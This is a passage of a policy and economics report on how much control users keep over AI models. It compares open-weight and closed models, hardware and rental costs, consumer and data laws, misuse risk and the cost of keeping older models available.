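The argument about misuse is harder for Stallman to answer because it concerns people other than the user. As OpenAI argued about GPT-3, a provider can cut off people who misuse a model only if it hasn't given them a copy. No contract could preserve that ability while giving every customer a copy, so this is a good reason to keep the most dangerous abilities behind a service. It is a much weaker reason for short notice, long data retention or restrictions on harmless tools, since a provider could improve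 all of those terms and still stop misuse.

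## What would give users more control, and at what cost?

Users get the most control by running an open-weight model on their own hardware, because nobody else can then withdraw it, change it or limit its use. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one on a broad index, and running the open model takes roughly $900,000 of servers. Renting an open model from one of several competing hosts costs far less and still frees users from any single company's decisions. Consumer law can give a subscriber notice, an easy way to cancel and sometimes a refund, but none of the laws discussed below gives anyone a right to keep a model.

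### What a downloaded copy secures

A downloaded model is a set of files that stays the same until its user replaces it. A business that has tested its processes on one version can keep running that version as long as it has working machines. Its prompts and documents stay on those machines, and no provider can cut off its access to the model.

The user still can't see which texts the model learned from. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses the term "open source" only for models whose developers also release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. People can train such a model further, but they can't rebuild it.

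A copy doesn't improve by itself either. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days after Kimi K3. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), the newer model scored about 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from about 44, though it was no larger and had no new round of basic training. To get that gain, K3 users have to install the new model and repeat their tests, and Moonshot could decide not to publish the next one.

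The licence can also restrict what people do with their copy. Amazon lets businesses use and modify its Ergo model commercially. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a licence specific to that model, so a company has to read the conditions before using it. Moonshot's licence for the older Kimi K2 required very large commercial products to display the model's name. Such terms matter little to a person working at home, but a business could build a product on a model and later grow large enough for a restriction to apply.

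### Three months behind, or much more

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones using a second Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. For each open model's score, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

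Epoch AI's own index shows a similar average gap of four months since January 2026. But the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on questions similar to the public ones, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably closer to the gap a customer with unusual work would see.

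How models compare also depends on the length of the task. Amazon (2026) published results for Ergo and a dozen other models. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 75.2%. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Fable scored 72.6%, Ergo 20.5% and Kimi 13.1%. Amazon designed that test itself, but Kimi also trailed Fable by a wide margin on a public test of scientific work, 35.7% to 70.2%.

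Users may therefore give up almost nothing by choosing an open model for short coding jobs, but those who want an agent to work alone for days give up most of what makes the newest closed models worth paying for. On the same long tasks, Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both leading closed models earlier in 2026. But closed models have improved so quickly at this kind of work that being a few months behind makes a big difference.

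### How much memory does a model need?

A machine has to hold all of a model's parameters in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Ergo has 1.1 trillion, and its smallest official file is 626 gigabytes. Gupta reports in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that the smallest setup in Ergo's instructions is a server with eight Nvidia H200 or B200 chips, which sells for $400,000 to $500,000.

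A server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, which is enough for Ergo and its users' stored conversations. Running Kimi takes two of these servers.

Smaller models can run on a compact desktop computer such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, which has 128 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA (2026) measured about 12 tokens a second on one of these machines with a 27-billion-parameter model. Eight linked machines ran GLM 5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 31 tokens a second for a single user and 67 tokens a second in total for eight simultaneous users.

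| Hardware | Largest model in these examples | Purchase price | Monthly cost over four years | Equivalent in $200 subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One desktop unit | 27 billion parameters | $5,000 | $110 | About half of one |
| Eight linked units | GLM 5.3, 753 billion | $40,000 | $880 | 4 |
| One eight-chip server | Ergo, 1.1 trillion | $450,000 | $10,300 | 51 |
| Two eight-chip servers | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion | $900,000 | $20,600 | 103 |

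*Monthly costs include electricity, for 160 hours on the desktop units and around the clock on the servers. The $5,000 is an assumption: Nvidia launched the DGX Spark at about $4,000 in 2025, and memory has become more expensive since.*

### Owning a server or renting tokens

Suppose a company buys an eight-chip server for $300,000 and uses it for four years, which works out to $6,250 a month. If the server draws 10 kilowatts continuously, electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $900 a month. The total is roughly $7,100, about the price of 36 $200-a-month subscriptions.

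The $300,000 price is too low for late 2026. At $450,000, the middle of the range Gupta gives, the same calculation comes to about $10,300 a month, or the price of 51 subscriptions. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that manufacturers have raised prices by as much as 45% months after customers signed contracts, because memory is scarce. A 45% increase would add $4,200 a month to the cost of this server. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports a further rise on systems that ship from early 2027. The company can recover some of the cost by selling its server after four years. A sale at $100,000 would lower the monthly cost by about $2,100.

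Comparing the cost of the same work is more useful than counting subscriptions, because the 51 subscribers get a stronger model with limits, while the server's owner gets a weaker one without them. Amazon sells Ergo through Bedrock, its service for renting models, at $1 per million input tokens, $3 per million output tokens and 3 cents per million cached tokens. This report's example hour of agent coding would cost about 69 cents there with 95% of its input cached, compared with $8.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

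The server costs the same whether one person uses it or a hundred. In this table, each programmer runs one agent for 160 hours a month.

| Programmers sharing the server | Cost of an hour of coding on the company's own server |
|---|---|
| 1 | $64 |
| 8 | $8.03 |
| 51 | $1.26 |
| 93 | $0.69 |

With eight programmers, the server is slightly cheaper than paying for GPT-6.2 Astra by the token, although Ergo may need more attempts or fail at work that Astra can do. The company needs 93 programmers to match the price of renting Ergo from Amazon, or about 20 agents running day and night, including weekends.

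At DeepSeek's published speeds, adjusted for Ergo's larger active size, 93 agents would use a little over half of an eight-chip server's capacity, but a single server is unlikely to run as efficiently as DeepSeek's large clusters. Gupta reports that ComputingForGeeks, a technical site, tested Ergo on a rented eight-chip server and found it cost about twice as much as Bedrock. The company also needs someone to look after the server. If that takes a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, it adds $4,200 a month and raises the break-even point from 93 programmers to about 130.

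Companies with fewer users can rent a whole server by the hour and load the model onto it. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, eight chips cost $24 an hour, or $3,840 for 160 hours. Renting is cheaper than owning unless the server runs for more than about 430 hours a month, or 59% of the time. Although someone else owns the machine, the company still chooses the model version and decides when to change it.

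### A small model at home

The price gap is even wider for someone who buys a computer just to run a small model. At 12 tokens a second, a desktop computer generates about 7 million tokens in 160 hours. Huxiu puts the peak price of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, probably a stronger model, at $1.50 for a million input tokens plus a million output tokens. Seven million of each would cost about $10, compared with $110 a month for the computer. If the computer ran nonstop, it would generate about 32 million tokens a month and cost $130, while DeepSeek would charge $47 at its peak price.

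It is also slow. This machine would take more than two hours to generate the 100,000 output tokens in the example hour of coding.

Running a model at home costs less for people who already have a suitable computer. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so a computer bought for games or video editing may be able to hold it. If the machine draws 200 watts, 160 hours of use cost about $6 in electricity, less than any paid ChatGPT or Claude plan. ChatGPT also has a free plan, so the main reasons to run a small model at home are privacy, working offline and keeping a version that nobody can change. For a doctor's notes or a lawyer's drafts, those may matter more than speed.

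### Renting from competing hosts

A customer can rent an open model without depending on its developer. MapleHill Labs' *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine versions of the Ergo service from seven companies two days after the model's release. Input cost $0.90 to $1.10 per million tokens and output $2.70 to $3.30. If one host raises its price, lowers a usage limit or closes the customer's account, the customer can send the same requests to another host, usually after changing little more than an address and a password.

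Competition keeps the hosts' prices close together, but open models aren't always cheap. Huxiu gives Moonshot's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro as $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Sol.

The hosts differ in ways a price list may not show. Most of Ergo's hosts store its parameters at 4 bits, while Amazon and one other company don't state the precision. One host accepts only a quarter as much text per request as the rest. In the first days after launch, availability ranged from 94.9% to 100%. At 94.9%, a service would be down for nearly 37 hours in a 30-day month, although most new services become more reliable over time.

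Customers can at least check what a host is serving them. Anyone can rent a server for an hour, load a genuine copy of Ergo and compare its token probabilities with the host's, if the host returns them.

Using a hosted model gives up some privacy, since the host's machine processes every prompt. Hosts also drop models that few people use. A customer who has kept the model's files can then still run it on a rented server, but at a higher price.

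Businesses seem to accept this trade-off for some of their work. Gupta cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 42% of businesses used open-weight models in production, mostly for routine and sensitive tasks.

### When a provider changes the plan

Many subscribers will stay with ChatGPT or Claude anyway, because they want the strongest models. The European Union's rules on digital services help them more than the other laws considered here.

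Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 covers consumers who receive a digital service over a period of time. A company may change the service beyond what its promises require only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The company must explain the change clearly and may not charge extra for it. If the change harms the consumer's use more than slightly, the company must announce it reasonably far in advance. The consumer then has at least 30 days to end the contract free of charge and get back any money paid for the remaining time.

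Halving an allowance, or withdrawing a model from someone who relies on it, would very probably count as more than a slight harm. A clause that lets a provider change plans at its discretion gives no reason for the change, so it may not satisfy the rule. But the directive's introduction mentions a growing number of users as a possible valid reason, and a provider short of computers could write that reason into its terms.

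The refund doesn't restore the old model or allowance, and it is small for anyone who pays by the month. A subscriber who loses a model halfway through a $20 month can recover about $10. Someone who paid $204 for a year of Claude Pro and leaves after four months would get $136.

Consumers lose the right to leave under Article 19 if the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost. That gives providers a reason to keep old models available, but a company that wants its machines for something else is unlikely to keep running an old model to avoid a few $10 refunds.

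Business customers can't use this directive, but the EU's Data Act helps them change suppliers. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025 and cover cloud services, probably including AI models that businesses rent through an API. A provider may require at most two months' notice, after which it normally has 30 days to complete the move. It must hand over the customer's data in a usable form. From January 12, 2027, it may not charge for the switch, although a customer that leaves a multi-year contract early may still owe a penalty.

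Under the Data Act, a business whose model is discontinued can take its prompts, files and records to a competitor. It can't take the model, because the Act excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. If the business paid to train a custom version on its own documents, it could take the documents but would have a hard time claiming the resulting parameters.

### Words on a button

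American law concentrates on what companies tell people when they sign up or cancel. Since January 2025, California has barred sellers from using words like "buy" for a digital product that they can later take away, unless they tell the customer that it is only a licence. This rule addresses the false beliefs that Perzanowski and Hoofnagle found among online shoppers. It doesn't help ChatGPT and Claude subscribers, because it exempts subscriptions that openly offer access only while the customer pays. It also exempts products that customers can download permanently and use without the seller.

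The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 federal law, requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a renewing subscription, get the customer's consent and provide a simple way to cancel. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a stricter rule that required cancelling to be as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the commission had skipped a required economic analysis.

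California has a stricter renewal law. A company must tell subscribers about a price increase 7 to 30 days before it takes effect and explain how to cancel. It must also tell them about other material changes to the terms, which could well include a large cut in usage limits at the same price. If so, the provider would have to tell subscribers about the cut and how to cancel, but it could still make the cut.

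Easy cancellation has some value when companies compete for the same users. OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew several cuts after complaints, and those complaints would have worried them less if subscribers couldn't leave.

### Australia's case against Microsoft

In October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans in Australia. When existing subscribers renewed, the yearly price rose from A$109 to A$159 for Personal and from A$139 to A$179 for Family. Microsoft told subscribers that they could accept the new plan or cancel.

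Subscribers could also move to Microsoft's "Classic" plan, which had no Copilot and cost the same as before. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the company had misled roughly 2.7 million people by hiding this plan until they started to cancel. Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to Classic.

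The commission complained about the missing information and didn't dispute Microsoft's right to add Copilot or raise the price. Microsoft could have avoided the dispute by mentioning the Classic plan in its email about the price rise. A similar case could help Claude or ChatGPT subscribers if a provider didn't tell them about an old plan that was still available, or advertised an allowance it didn't deliver, but not if it openly halved the allowance and offered no alternative.

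The case also shows that a company can sometimes preserve a choice at little cost. Word works without Copilot, so a Classic subscriber probably costs Microsoft less to serve than one with Copilot. Keeping an old AI model available, by contrast, requires separate machines to run it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The most serious objection to open-weight models is that they can be misused. OpenAI argued in 2020 that it couldn't take back a published model, and open models have become far more capable since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. It built the attacks from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

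Z.ai can suspend such users on its own servers, but it can't do anything about copies on other people's machines. This means a law firm can keep using the version it has, but so can a criminal.

Developers can try to remove dangerous abilities before they publish a model. Moonshot said that it cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the parameters (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This makes misuse harder, but someone with enough skill and computing power can train the missing ability back in. It also makes the model less useful to ordinary programmers, who need to find security flaws too.

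Releasing open models a few months after closed ones would partly address this problem, because software companies could use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws in their products before the open models arrive. The delay helps only if companies do that work and users install the fixes.

### Who pays for a free model?

A developer that publishes its model has to recover the cost of training while other companies sell access to the same model. Those companies pay for chips but not for research, so they can charge less.

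Moonshot has managed this so far. Huxiu cites a Bloomberg report that the company's annualized revenue passed $1 billion by August 2026, up from $300 million in June, and could reach $2 billion by the end of the year. Many customers evidently prefer to pay the developer even when they could go elsewhere. Moonshot also waited 12 days after launching K3.1 Pro before publishing the parameters, so it could briefly sell the model without competition.

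Amazon has a different reason to give Ergo away, because it earns money when customers run the model in its data centres. It also optimised Ergo for its own chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easily businesses could initially run the model themselves. If every customer ran Ergo on its own servers, Amazon would have much less reason to pay for a successor.

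Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability, which fits the evidence here. Open models trail closed ones by three to six months, so their developers know how to build strong models. But each new model costs more, and a company can stop publishing them whenever that suits it better. Copies people already have would still work but would fall further behind every month.

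### Keeping old models running

Providers could give subscribers more control without publishing anything, by promising to keep each model available for several years. They object that old models take up machines they need for new ones.

Keeping an older model available may cost less than that suggests if enough people use it. If the model needs at least 16 chips at $3 an hour each, keeping it available costs about $35,000 a month. With 100,000 users, that is 35 cents each, and the extra cost is lower because those users would need chips for a newer model anyway. With 500 users, it is $70 each, which is more than most of them pay for their plan.

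Thirty old models would need 480 chips and cost about $1.1 million a month at this minimum scale. Anthropic spent $3.3 billion a month on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so even ten times the cost of those models would be only about 0.3% of its computing bill. The true cost would be higher, because engineers have to adapt old models to new servers and keep their safeguards up to date. Still, capacity is a good reason to move unpopular models to a more expensive plan, but a weak one for giving two weeks' notice before withdrawing a model that has hundreds of thousands of users.

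A provider that doesn't want to run an old model could publish its parameters instead and let other companies decide whether enough people would pay for it. The provider would often lose few sales, since open models already outperform closed ones from a year or two ago. But competitors could study how the provider built the model, and if the model later turned out to be dangerous, the provider could not take it back.
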